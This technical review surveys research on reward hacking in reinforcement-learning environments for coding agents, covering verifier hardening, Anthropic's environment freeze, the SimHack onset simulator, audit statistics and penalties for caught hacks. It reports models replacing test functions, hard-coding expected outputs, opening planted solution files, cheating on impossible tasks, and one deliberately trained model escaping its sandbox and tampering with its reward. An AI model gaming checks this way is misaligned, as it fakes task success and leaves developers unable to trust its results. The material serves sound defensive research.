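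*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) gives the attacker read-only access to that code. When an attack earns the reward, a judge decides whether it was a hack, an honest solution or something unexplained. The judge is needed because an attacker may solve the task by accident, and a repair based on that attempt could make the tests reject correct work. Judges make mistakes, so *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* confirms each exploit on SWE-bench Verified by running it and comparing the result with the reference fix.

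Xiaomi's stopping rule is stricter than a fixed budget, but it still depends on how capable the hack agent is and how often it tries. If an exploit succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 50 attempts will miss it 95% of the time. Xiaomi's training run produces about 25,000 rollouts per step, so a hack that rare could turn up many times if the flaw is widespread. A sensible precaution is to run a final test with a different, stronger attacker than the one that guided the repairs. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* ran its loop with Gemini 3 Flash, then tested the repaired environments with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

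### Repairing and certifying again

A repair can break an environment. Stricter tests may reject legitimate solutions, and a thorough cleanup may delete something the project needs. So the developer has to repeat both the solvability check and the search for exploits after each repair.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was automatically reviewing all its environments before and during training runs, but a person had to decide on every flag. New environments arrived faster than the system could vet them, and hacks and configuration errors accumulated faster than staff could fix or filter them. In February, the company had already rolled back three days of one run because of reward hacking. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

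In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and introduced a common specification for rewards and environments. The people responsible for each environment tested and fixed it, and every fixed environment had to pass a new certification before entering another run. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repairs. That figure includes broken tasks and misconfigurations, so the share with exploitable rewards was presumably lower.

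Even so, some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. In some cases the automated monitors had correctly flagged them, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives. Other flaws went undetected. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A developer could also recheck a random sample of dismissed flags to estimate how often reviewers were wrong to dismiss them.

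Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable, to see what defective environments can do. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. This is good evidence that training heavily on hackable environments is harmful, but the experiment didn't measure how much damage a few such environments do in a large, mostly sound mixture.

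Some flaws may do little harm. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites an experiment on simple Python problems in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems. When checks flag too many flaws to fix at once, it seems reasonable to fix loopholes that work across many tasks before tests that miss an edge case.

### Predicting when hacking will take over

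Some loopholes will probably survive these checks, so it would help to know how quickly their exploitation would spread during a planned run. Deng and colleagues built SimHack, a simulator that predicts when reward hacking will begin under a given training recipe (the starting model, the order of the tasks, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts). The hack rate before training was not enough to predict this, since a higher rate did not necessarily mean that hacking began earlier.

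SimHack ignores the model's weights. For each training puzzle, it tracks only the probability that a rollout will be correct, a hack, or something else. A simulation works as follows:

1. Estimate the starting probabilities by sampling the untrained model, 1,024 times per puzzle for the loophole with the replaceable test function.
2. Pick the puzzles that the recipe schedules for the next training step, and draw random outcomes for their rollouts from the current probabilities.
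3. Compare each outcome's reward with the others on the same puzzle, as GRPO does.
4. Use the results to update the probabilities for every puzzle, including those not in this batch.
5. Continue to the end of the run, then repeat the whole simulation to get a range of onset steps.

The update in the fourth step has the form

Sₜ₊₁ ∝ α(Bₜ) ⊙ Sₜ + β(Bₜ)

where Sₜ holds the probabilities at step t, Bₜ holds the outcomes drawn in that step, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The α term strengthens or weakens tendencies that a puzzle already has. The β term adds to them directly, so a rewarded hack on one puzzle can increase hacking on another where it was almost absent. In practice, SimHack applies the update to log-odds, such as log(p_hack / p_other), which keeps the probabilities valid.

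SimHack tracks two behaviours across 992 puzzles, so a separate effect for every pair would need almost four million numbers. It instead gives each puzzle and behaviour a few short lists of numbers, some for how strongly it influences others and some for how strongly it responds. Multiplying the matching lists gives the effect of one on the other. Deng and colleagues choose the numbers that make the outcomes observed at each step of real reference runs as likely as possible.

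They collected 325 runs with two sizes of Qwen3 and two loopholes, which produced more than 19.3 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU hours. For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then predicted onset for the 4-billion-parameter model under eight other recipes. They had also actually trained the larger model ten times under each of those eight.

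| Method | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the target recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The rank correlation measures how well a method orders the recipes from earliest to latest onset, with 1 for a perfect ordering. The simulator beats real runs because onset varies so much between repeats that five runs give only a rough estimate of the median. SimHack's advantage nearly disappears for the 20th percentile, a more cautious estimate of how long a run can safely last.

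The average also includes one recipe, with a lower learning rate, for which both methods had an error of exactly zero. The hacking rate probably never reached one half during that run, in which case the paper records the final step as the onset. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is about 12.9%.

The ten reference runs used about 133 GPU hours, and one run of the larger model uses about 49. SimHack therefore starts to save computing power after about three candidate recipes, not counting the initial sampling.

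### Which training choices bring hacking forward

Deng and colleagues found that starting with easy puzzles, a common practice, made hacking start earlier than many other orders did. They suggest that this order concentrates the hard puzzles late in training, and that hacks have little competition on those puzzles because honest passes are rare. Using more rollouts per puzzle also made hacking start earlier, probably because it makes a rare hack easier to discover. At a hack rate of 1%, going from 16 to 64 rollouts raises a group's chance of containing a hack from 15% to 47%.

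The researchers also used SimHack to choose a better puzzle order. They simulated a range of curricula, then trained on four promising ones of their own design. These left the loophole open, but onset came 96.6% later on average than with four baseline orders, so the model trained for almost twice as long before hacking took over. The share of puzzles it solved honestly before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. However, the baselines included the easy-first order and one that put the most hack-prone puzzles first, so the gain over a random order may be smaller.

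SimHack can also rank puzzles by how strongly a hack on one spreads to the rest. When a loophole rewarded programs for passing only the visible examples, the top-ranked puzzle was one where the model hard-coded a few expected outputs. Such blatant hacks were at first rarer than ordinary wrong answers that happened to pass, but they eventually dominated training. A developer who looked only at the most frequent failures could have missed them.

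SimHack's main limitation is that it needs reference runs with the same loophole and the same pool of puzzles, plus a detector that labels the hacks. Anyone who has all this already knows about the loophole and would usually do better to close it. Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack separately for each loophole, so it's unclear whether a curriculum that delays one hack would delay another. They also used small models that wrote single programs without tools.

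### When models don't learn to hack

A model won't necessarily learn to use a loophole that is left open. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker shows whether a solution that passes the flawed one is correct. The problem descriptions contain hints that make it possible to work out the flaw.

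The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried many variations of the setup. Unless the prompt asked for hacks, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all. In one example run, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent hacks in that run were genuine attempts at the task, with bugs that the weak tests missed.

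This looks inconsistent with Wong and colleagues' result, in which a smaller Qwen3 model was hacking regularly within 100 steps. The most likely explanation is that the LeetCode loophole was the same in every puzzle, so each success made the model more likely to use the trick on all of them. With 26 types of exploit, the model learns little from a success on one problem that it can use on most of the others, unless it generalizes from one kind of hack to another.

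Fine-tuning experiments suggest that Qwen3 rarely hacks unless the prompt asks it to. EleutherAI trained models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 new ones. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen3-32B in less than 5%.

A model may also hack rarely because it lacks the ability. According to the model card for *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, a Qwen3-8B variant built to reward hack, the standard Qwen3-8B exploited the flaw in only 0.9% of attempts on a later version of these problems, even when the prompt described the flaw and asked for a hack. The variant did so in 2.1% of attempts. A low hack rate in a weak model is therefore poor evidence that an environment is safe for a stronger one.

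### Looking for early signs

In a second study, EleutherAI tried to measure a model's tendency to hack while actual hacks were still rare. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model, the donor, on exploits without any written reasoning. They then had the donor write out its reasoning, gave the opening words to the original model, and let it finish. This produces more hacks than normal sampling, so they correct for it with importance sampling. Each hack counts in proportion to

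p(y) / q(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the original model would have written the opening y by itself, and q(y) is the probability that the donor would. If the donor is 1,000 times more likely to write that opening, the hack counts as one thousandth of a hack.

The estimates were poor early in training, when they mattered most. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated a hack rate of about 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. Early estimates were generally too low by two to five orders of magnitude, and some later ones exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability. The researchers traced the early failures to the kind of reasoning they had injected. Most early hacks followed ordinary reasoning that didn't mention exploiting anything, and hacks that looked deliberate became common only later.

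The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the cases in which hacking later passed 10% from those in which it did not. But the test was easy, as it covered only 16 cases and eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, so it is not yet known whether the method would work in a real run.

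### What the checks cannot find

Checks before training can only find flaws that the attacker can exploit and the judge can recognize. The model changes during training and may start to behave in ways that these checks didn't cover. In the Maco-RL run, a language model graded some office tasks. Zhang and colleagues found a rollout at step 93 that had earned the full reward even though 90 of its tool calls over 144 turns were invalid. The grader was too lenient, but this became a serious problem only once the model started producing many malformed calls.

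Other shortcuts can exist even in an environment without flaws. If a task needs the web, the agent may easily find a published solution, but blocking access would prevent it from learning a skill the developer wants to train. Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as cheating. Adams and colleagues describe an agent that, while working on a graphics task, found a well-known program for a similar problem on its author's website. The agent drew on the program without copying it directly, as a good programmer might.

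For these reasons, Xiaomi kept auditing rollouts throughout training, even though its hack agent had stopped finding new exploits. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts for both models. This is encouraging, but Xiaomi also set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero during training, so we can't tell how much the earlier checks helped. The figure also leaves out any hacks the audits missed.

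## Measuring the gap between the training reward and the intended result

A run with an open loophole can look healthy, because the training reward keeps rising. To find out whether the intended result is improving too, developers compare the pass rates of the weak and strong verifiers:

gap = weak pass rate − strong pass rate

If 60% of rollouts pass the visible tests and 45% pass a protected suite, the gap is 15 percentage points. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the classic warning sign, in which an imperfect reward keeps rising as optimization against it continues, while the true reward peaks and then falls.

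### Tracking the gap

The gap equals the hack rate only if every rollout that passes the strong verifier also passes the weak one, as Li and colleagues assume. With real test suites, some rollouts may pass only the strong check, and then

gap = share passing only the weak check − share passing only the strong check

The two kinds of error can cancel out. This could happen with MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with a few original tests per task and a much larger set of extra ones. According to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Chuyifei Zhang, 2026), the two sets share no tests on 313 of 378 tasks. It is safer to run the strong verifier on rollouts that passed the weak one and count how many fail, though these false passes include accidents as well as hacks.

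A run should log false passes both as a share of all rollouts and as a share of passes, because the two can move in opposite directions. If the weak pass rate rises from 40% to 80% while the share of passes that are false falls from 10% to 8%, false passes rise from 4% to 6.4% of all rollouts.

A growing gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model is getting worse at the task. Write p for the weak pass rate and q for the false share of passes, so that p(1 − q) of all rollouts are correct. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that this quantity falls when

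p · q̇ > (1 − q) · ṗ

where the dots stand for rates of change. At p = 60% and q = 20%, one extra point of pass rate adds 0.8 points of correct rollouts. If q rises by more than 1.33 points in the same period, the gain disappears and correctness falls.

Li and colleagues ran the strong verifier on every training rollout, purely for measurement, so they could plot the hack rate and the share of correct rollouts at each step. On repository tasks, developers usually have to estimate both curves from a random sample of rollouts.

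An average over all environments can obscure which ones cause the gap. Chuyifei Zhang trained a small Qwen model on 250 MBPP tasks, using the original tests as the reward. On the 77 tasks that a check before training had marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded rollouts failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Developers can sort false passes by environment to find what to repair. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during a different training run, guided by audits of that run's rollouts.

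Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, found that agents hacked more on difficult tasks, meaning those that take longer to solve honestly. For a training run, the starting model's strong pass rate is a reasonable measure of difficulty, but the current weak pass rate is not, because a hard task looks easy once the model has learned to hack it.

The gap also tends to grow with the size of the program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests check the same features in combination. For each program, the gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. The 90th percentile of this gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although the relationship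 was loose (R² = 0.21).

Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. Their agents produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized test inputs, but other agents wrote features that worked separately and failed together, as an honest but weak programmer might. Weaker models also had larger gaps, which fits a lack of skill at least as well as a tendency to cheat. Developers should therefore measure the starting model's gap with the same tests and look for increases during training.

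### Why training logs cannot reveal false passes

Measuring the gap takes extra work, so it would be convenient if the ordinary training logs were enough. Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, they are not. Their proof rests on these assumptions:

- The weak verifier is fixed, outputs pass or fail, and never rejects a correct response.
- Whether a response is correct does not change during training.
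- The log contains every prompt, response and verdict, along with the model's weights, the gradients and anything computed from them.
- Neither training nor monitoring uses any other information about correctness, so any response that passed could be wrong.

Suppose that every response that passes the verifier is correct in one training run, while some of those same responses are wrong in another. Both runs start from the same weights. If the random choices are also the same, the model receives the same prompt and writes the same response in both runs. The verifier returns the same verdict, so the update is the same too. This holds at every step, so the two logs are identical. An alarm based on the log must therefore go off in both runs or in neither, which means its chance of detecting hacks equals its chance of a false alarm.

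Knowing that some passing responses are hacks doesn't help identify which ones. For any split of the passing responses into correct and wrong ones, swapping the two labels leaves the log unchanged. A monitor that uses only the log therefore labels each response the same way before and after the swap, and is wrong in one of the two cases. For any given response, the monitor's error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. By the same argument, no method that uses only the log can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses.

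Moya and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated contextual bandit, a simple learning problem in which a model is given a situation, picks one response and immediately gets a reward. When 10% of passing responses were wrong at the start, reward and correctness both improved. With 30%, correctness improved at first and then declined, and with 50%, it declined throughout. They then scored a single run, with the same training data, under two definitions of correctness. Every passing response was correct under one definition, but many were wrong under the other.

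The researchers also trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a wrong answer whose last two digits were right, and fine-tuning had already taught the model to copy it about as often as it solved the task. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts passed the verifier, but only 2.2% were correct. This shows how far reward and correctness can diverge, but not how far they are likely to in practice, because the researchers made the hack so easy.

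The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible definition of correctness, but it still allows for a monitor that uses additional knowledge of the task. For example, someone who reads a program and sees that it replaces the test function knows something about correctness that isn't in the verdicts.

### What reward, drift and length can suggest

Unusual training curves can help developers find reward hacking. A sudden jump in reward is suspicious if genuine progress has been slow, and Poolside found its leaked solutions after such a jump. But a steady curve is weak evidence that the reward is sound. In Chuyifei Zhang's experiment, false passes made up about 15% of rewarded rollouts from the first training steps and stayed near that level, so there was no jump to notice.

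Another common measure is the KL divergence, which describes how far the model's distribution of responses has moved from that of a reference, usually the starting model. Moya and colleagues use a standard inequality to connect it to hacking:

|h − h₀| ≤ √(K / 2)

Here h is the probability of a hack under the current model, h₀ is the probability under the starting model, and K is the divergence in nats. At K = 0.02, the hack rate can have changed by at most 10 percentage points. At K = 2, the bound reaches 100 percentage points and no longer limits the change.

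Long rollouts reach that level quickly, because K is summed over all the tokens in a response. A divergence of 0.001 nats per token comes to 2 nats after 2,000 tokens. K also doesn't distinguish reward hacking from real improvement, since a model that learns to program better moves away from its starting point too.

Response length can rise or fall when a model tries to hack the reward. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, reports that attempted exploits used 0.05 to 0.45 times as many tokens as honest runs on the same task, though none earned the reward. In two of the three model families that Chuyifei Zhang trained, false passes were 24 to 29 tokens longer than genuine ones. A drop in length is a good reason to read some of the short rollouts, but it can't be used to calculate a hack rate.

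### Stronger tests and human review

The most direct outside evidence of the gap comes from a protected test suite that the agent can't read or change. The suite's results have to stay out of the reward, because training on them would make the suite another weak verifier. Protected tests miss copied solutions that work, which is one reason to use other methods alongside them. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* notes that EvilGenie, a reward hacking benchmark, compares protected tests with language-model judges and a check for edited test files.

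A rollout can fail the stronger suite even when its code is not wrong. Chuyifei Zhang classified all 2,821 false passes from one model family under written rules that a person had approved. Only 47.6% contained wrong code. The rest failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. A gap based on the raw test results would have been about twice as large as the real one.

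If no protected test suite exists, a language model can write one. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent that lists the requirements in the task description and looks for any that a passing solution may violate. For each suspected fault, the agent writes a test that the reference solution must pass and the suspect solution must fail. A second agent rejects tests that demand something the description doesn't ask for.

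Yao and colleagues applied this to 4,487 passing solutions from five benchmarks and refuted 34.4% of them, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. On three of the benchmarks, they also tried auditing randomly chosen solutions and running each confirmed test on every other solution to the same task, which found 72.4% of the faults at 15.4% of the cost. The solutions came from finished models, so these percentages don't predict the gap in a training run.

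Running each generated test on the reference solution is essential. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to block exploits failed on the correct fix. A test that passes this check may still require an incidental detail of the reference solution. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that researchers on the SWE-ABS project found such tests in 53 of 500 tasks before their main evaluation.

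A good safeguard is to check each new test against several acceptable solutions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) does this for SWE-Gym, a set of repository tasks. The paper keeps a test only if it accepts the reference fix and every sampled patch that reviewers did not label a false pass.

*SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates generated tests on a larger scale, with 82,579 candidate patches for 619 tasks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites its finding that only 9.21% of test suites written by language models both accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones. This figure may be too low, because SWEPatchTest counts a patch as correct if it passes the official tests. A generated suite is therefore marked wrong when it correctly judges a patch that the official tests misjudge.

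The number of false passes also depends on how strictly developers define "wrong". *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* compared 873 test-passing patches from the training data of an open coding agent with the reference fixes.

| Standard | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Behaves differently from the reference on some input | 60.7% |
| Behaves differently on an input that the issue describes | 19.4% |
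| A language model judges the difference to be a wrong fix | 6.9% |

A second language model reviewed the same differences, and no person labelled any of the cases. The estimates ranged from 6.4%, counting only patches that both models classified as wrong, to 10.5%, counting patches that either model classified as wrong.

Human review can resolve some of these disputes, but reviewers also need clear rules. Chuyifei Zhang first checked 24 false passes by hand and had to discard the exercise because eight verdicts depended on quirks of the test suites. In a second attempt, new evidence overturned six of 20 verdicts that a program was wrong. The share of false passes that counted as truly wrong fell from 68.8% to 47.6% as the rules improved. It makes sense to reserve human review for cases where the tests and a language model disagree, plus a random sample of the others to check for mistakes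 that both make.

### Impossible tasks and planted loopholes

Another approach is to build tasks on which hacks are easy to recognize. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes ordinary coding tasks and changes the tests so that they contradict the description. One version changes a single expected output, for example from 2 to 3. Another keeps the original test and adds a second one that requires a different output for the same input. The prompt tells the agent to follow the description, so any pass violates the instructions.

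Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For tasks based on SWE-bench, the researchers checked whether the original fix and an empty patch both failed these tests, and removed any task where either passed. They couldn't do this for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, because it has no standard solutions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed output and 2.9% of the equivalent puzzles. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt but 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report faulty tests. In August 2026, Roth and colleagues tested four newer models on impossible tasks, and each cheated on 78% to 100% of them.

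Planted loopholes allow a similar measurement on tasks that the agent can solve honestly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduces this method and defines each hack as a rule that is true exactly when the agent takes a particular action in a particular situation. Roth and colleagues apply it to the 89 tasks of Terminal Bench by adding a folder named "admin" that contains the solution and the hidden tests. A file watcher logs every attempt to read or change them.

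The experiment used five models and five prompts, with 2,225 attempts in total. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent opened a planted file.

| Model | No warning | General warning against hacking | Ban on reading the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0.0% |
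| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The file watcher records only these two hacks, so Roth and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds on all reward hacking. However, a flag proves only that the agent opened a file. The note in the folder explains what the files are for but does not explicitly forbid reading them, so some unwarned agents may not have seen this as cheating. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the solution and offered to redo the task without it.

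The two methods measure different tendencies. Of the four models that Roth and colleagues tested with both, GLM-5.2 opened planted files most often but cheated least on impossible tasks. Neither result is a substitute for measuring the hack rate in a training run, where the tasks, prompts and loopholes are different.

Impossible tasks are more useful for following one model over time. EleutherAI proposes "canaries", easily hackable problems in an evaluation set that could show when hacking emerges. Developers could run every checkpoint on the same canaries with the same prompt. They must not train on these tasks, because rewarding a pass on an impossible task would teach the model to hack.

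### Testing the verifier before training

Developers can also estimate how misleading a reward will be before they train on it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied this outside coding, in a setting where the true reward could be calculated exactly. A model had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, and a program worked out which details of the request had determined the decision.

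The researchers degraded the exact verifier in seven ways and tested each version on prepared explanations of known quality. They measured each version's selection error, which is how often it scored the worse of two explanations higher across all pairs, with a tie counted as half an error. They also measured whether each version scored explanations too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic).

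One optimistic verifier, with a selection error of 0.208, rewarded explanations for citing enough details to determine the decision but did not penalize irrelevant details. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on it learned to cite almost everything. The model's score from the flawed verifier reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained on the exact reward reached an average true score of 0.871. In a single run, training with a language-model judge that had a selection error of 0.090 and a slight pessimistic bias did no measurable harm, and the final true score was 0.865.

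The size of the damage was harder to predict than its direction. In the original runs, training with this optimistic verifier lowered the true score by 0.218 on average, compared with training on the exact reward. In ten runs with a second implementation, the drop was between 0.017 and 0.096. The test seems useful for rejecting bad verifiers, but not for deciding how much damage a run can tolerate.

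A pass-or-fail verifier for code gives a correct program and a false pass the same reward, so each such pair counts as half an error. The selection error therefore depends on how many false passes the test set contains, and the fairest test set is the model's own output. Chuyifei Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated the share of passing programs that failed the extra tests. This share predicted fairly well which tasks would reward false passes during training (rank correlation 0.80).

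Sixteen samples can still miss a serious flaw. On one hard task, only four samples passed the original tests, and all four also passed the extra ones. Chuyifei Zhang calculated that this result was compatible with a false-pass rate as high as 60%. The method also works best for mistakes the model already makes, because sixteen samples would rarely include a hack as uncommon as the one in the LeetCode environment was before training.

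### How many random audits are enough

During training, a random audit gives every passing rollout the same chance of selection. If a fraction q of passes are false, the chance that n independent audits find none is

(1 − q)ⁿ

At q = 1%, 100 audits find nothing 37% of the time. To see what a clean result rules out, set this expression equal to 0.05 and solve for q. The solution is the 95% upper bound on the false share of passes:

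q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Random audits | Chance of finding none if 1% of passes are false | Chance of finding none if 0.1% are false | 95% upper bound if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 97% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% | 37% | 0.3% |

If 300 audited passes are all clean, the upper bound on false passes is therefore near 1% of passes. If 40% of rollouts pass, that is about 0.4% of all rollouts. In a run the size of Xiaomi's, with roughly 25,000 rollouts per step, there could still be up to about 100 false passes in every step.

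Detecting a change in the false share takes many audits. Suppose the share doubles from 5% to 10% between two checkpoints, and developers audit 200 passes at each. The standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, so even this doubling is barely distinguishable from chance. Pooling audits from several steps gives a larger sample but delays the warning if hacking is spreading quickly.

The formulas also assume that the audits are independent, but false passes tend to cluster in a few flawed tasks. Chuyifei Zhang estimated that 47.6% of false passes were truly wrong. If the 2,821 cases had been independent, the 95% interval would have been about 46% to 49%. Allowing for clusters, it was 36% to 61%, roughly what 66 independent cases would give. Auditing one rollout from each of 300 tasks is therefore much more informative about the whole run than auditing ten from each of 30.

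Errors in the strong verifier also change the calculation. If it catches only 80% of false passes, finding no failures in 300 audits puts the upper bound at about 1.25% instead of 1%. If it wrongly rejects 1% of correct programs, 300 audits will produce about three false alarms even if every program is correct, so someone has to examine each failure before counting it as a hack.

When hacks are rare, most programs checked in a random audit are correct. Developers can find more hacks by auditing suspicious rollouts first, but the share of hacks in that sample doesn't estimate the overall hack rate, so they should also audit a small random sample.

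## Choosing which solutions to audit when strong checks are expensive

Random audits measure hacking, but they don't reduce it unless the results change the reward. If the strong verifier is too expensive to run on every passing rollout, developers have to choose which passing rollouts to audit and what reward to give a caught hack. Li and colleagues study the two choices separately and find that getting either one wrong can let hacking continue.

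Write a for the reward of a pass, b for the reward of an ordinary failure, and c for the reward of a caught hack. If developers audit a hack with probability π, its expected reward changes by

π(c − a)

When advantages are centered, the expected update depends on the audits only through the product of the audit probability and the deduction. Auditing a hack one time in three and deducting 6 points therefore has the same expected effect as always auditing it and deducting 2. The rarer audit makes each update noisier, which also matters.

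### What to pay a caught hack

Giving a caught hack the same reward as a failure, which is 0.5 in the LeetCode environment, can stop a group from reinforcing hacking without discouraging it. In the earlier example group of 4 hacks and 12 failures, all 16 rollouts would then receive 0.5 and every advantage would be zero. Uncaught hacks in other groups would still be reinforced.

Li and colleagues instead use a reflected penalty, which puts a caught hack as far below a failure as a pass is above it:

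c = 2b − a = 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5

| Reward for each caught hack | Advantage of the 4 hacks | Advantage of the 12 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 | −1.68 | +0.56 |

The penalty turns every reward r in the group into 2b − r. This flips the sign of each reward's deviation from the group mean and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the penalty exactly negates each advantage.

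With normalized advantages, any reward below 0.5 for caught hacks would reverse the advantages in this group, because dividing by σ removes the size of the gap. Hacking also disappeared in one run with a penalty of −0.25. The exact reward matters more when a group contains honest passes. If two of the four passes were honest, a reward of 0.5 would give the two caught hacks an advantage of −0.37, while a reward of −2.5 would give them −1.94.

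Li and colleagues audited the eight LeetCode groups with the fewest passes at each training step. When they gave caught hacks a reward of 0.5, the hack rate over the last ten steps was 46.4%. With a reward of −2.5, the hack rate was 0.04%, and the run needed 53% as many strong checks.

Even auditing every pass did not reliably stop hacking when a caught hack earned 0.5. Three such runs ended with hack rates of 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4%, while three runs with the reflected penalty ended at zero. One likely reason is that some rollouts solve the puzzle and also replace the test function. These rollouts pass the strong verifier and keep their full reward, which reinforces the replacement. With the reflected penalty, at most 0.12% of late rollouts still replaced the function.

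### Which groups to audit first

Because GRPO scores each rollout relative to its group, an uncaught hack gets the largest advantage when few other rollouts in the group pass. Li and colleagues define a group's hack mass as the sum of its hacks' advantages divided by the group size K. An audit should make this value as negative as possible.

Suppose that every pass in a group is a hack. Auditing the whole group with the reflected penalty lowers the hack mass by 0.47 if there is one pass, and by the same amount if there are fifteen. But the group with one pass needs one strong check, while the other needs fifteen. In general, if the passes in a group with k passes are all hacks with probability ρₖ and all correct otherwise, each check lowers the expected hack mass by

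dₖ = 2ρₖ √((K − 1)(K − k) / (K³k))

This leads to a simple rule, which Li and colleagues call low-pass budgeted audits:

1. Run the weak verifier on every rollout and count the passes in each group.
2. Set the budget as a fraction p of all passes in the batch.
3. Sort the groups that have at least one pass from fewest to most passes, breaking ties at random.
4. Audit every pass in each group, in that order, until the next group no longer fits in the budget.
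5. Audit that group with probability equal to the remaining budget divided by its number of passes.
6. Pay each caught hack 2b − a, recompute the advantages and update the model.

For example, if two checks remain and the next group has five passing solutions, the developer audits all five with probability 2/5. The expected number of checks is then two, which matches the remaining budget.

The paper proves that this rule minimizes the expected hack mass among rules that audit whole groups, choose them by pass count alone, and give every caught hack the same reward. The proof assumes that the mix of hacks and honest passes in a group depends only on its pass count, and that the value of a check, dₖ, is never negative and never increases with k. Under these conditions, the developer uses the limited audit budget on the most valuable checks first.

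The condition on dₖ could fail if hacks were concentrated in groups where nearly every solution passes, because checks on low-pass groups would then mostly find honest solutions. Li and colleagues tested it on frozen batches from both environments, at several budgets and penalties. Their rule was optimal in 123 of 144 cases and very close to optimal in the rest.

### Why weighting random audits can fail

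With random audits and the same penalty, a hack audited with probability 0.33 has an expected reward of 3.5 − 0.33 × 6, or about 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 for a failure. Under this reflected penalty, hacking has a higher expected reward than failing unless developers catch at least half of the hacks. Auditing low-pass groups first concentrates nearly all the audits on the groups where an uncaught hack would gain the most reward.

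Inverse-probability weighting fixes the expected reward by making the penalty larger when audits are rarer. A caught hack earns

a + (c − a) / p

so its expected reward is exactly c, as if developers had audited everything. In *Countdown-Code*, where a pass earns 1.2 and a well-formed failure earns 0.2, the reflected penalty is −0.8. At p = 0.28, weighting turns this into −5.94.

With centered advantages, this gives the same expected update as a full audit. Dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation σ breaks this equality, because one extreme reward raises σ for the whole group. In a group of K solutions, a normalized advantage can't fall below −(K − 1)/√K, or about −2.47 when K = 8, however large the penalty is.

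If an audit catches one hack in a *Countdown-Code* group of four hacks and four failures, that hack gets an advantage of −2.42, but the three uncaught hacks still get +0.59 each. Averaged over all possible audit outcomes, the group's hack mass is +0.016, compared with −0.468 under a full audit. When single passes were weighted this way in training, the late hack rate was 19.1% with normalization and 0.8% without it, in one run each.

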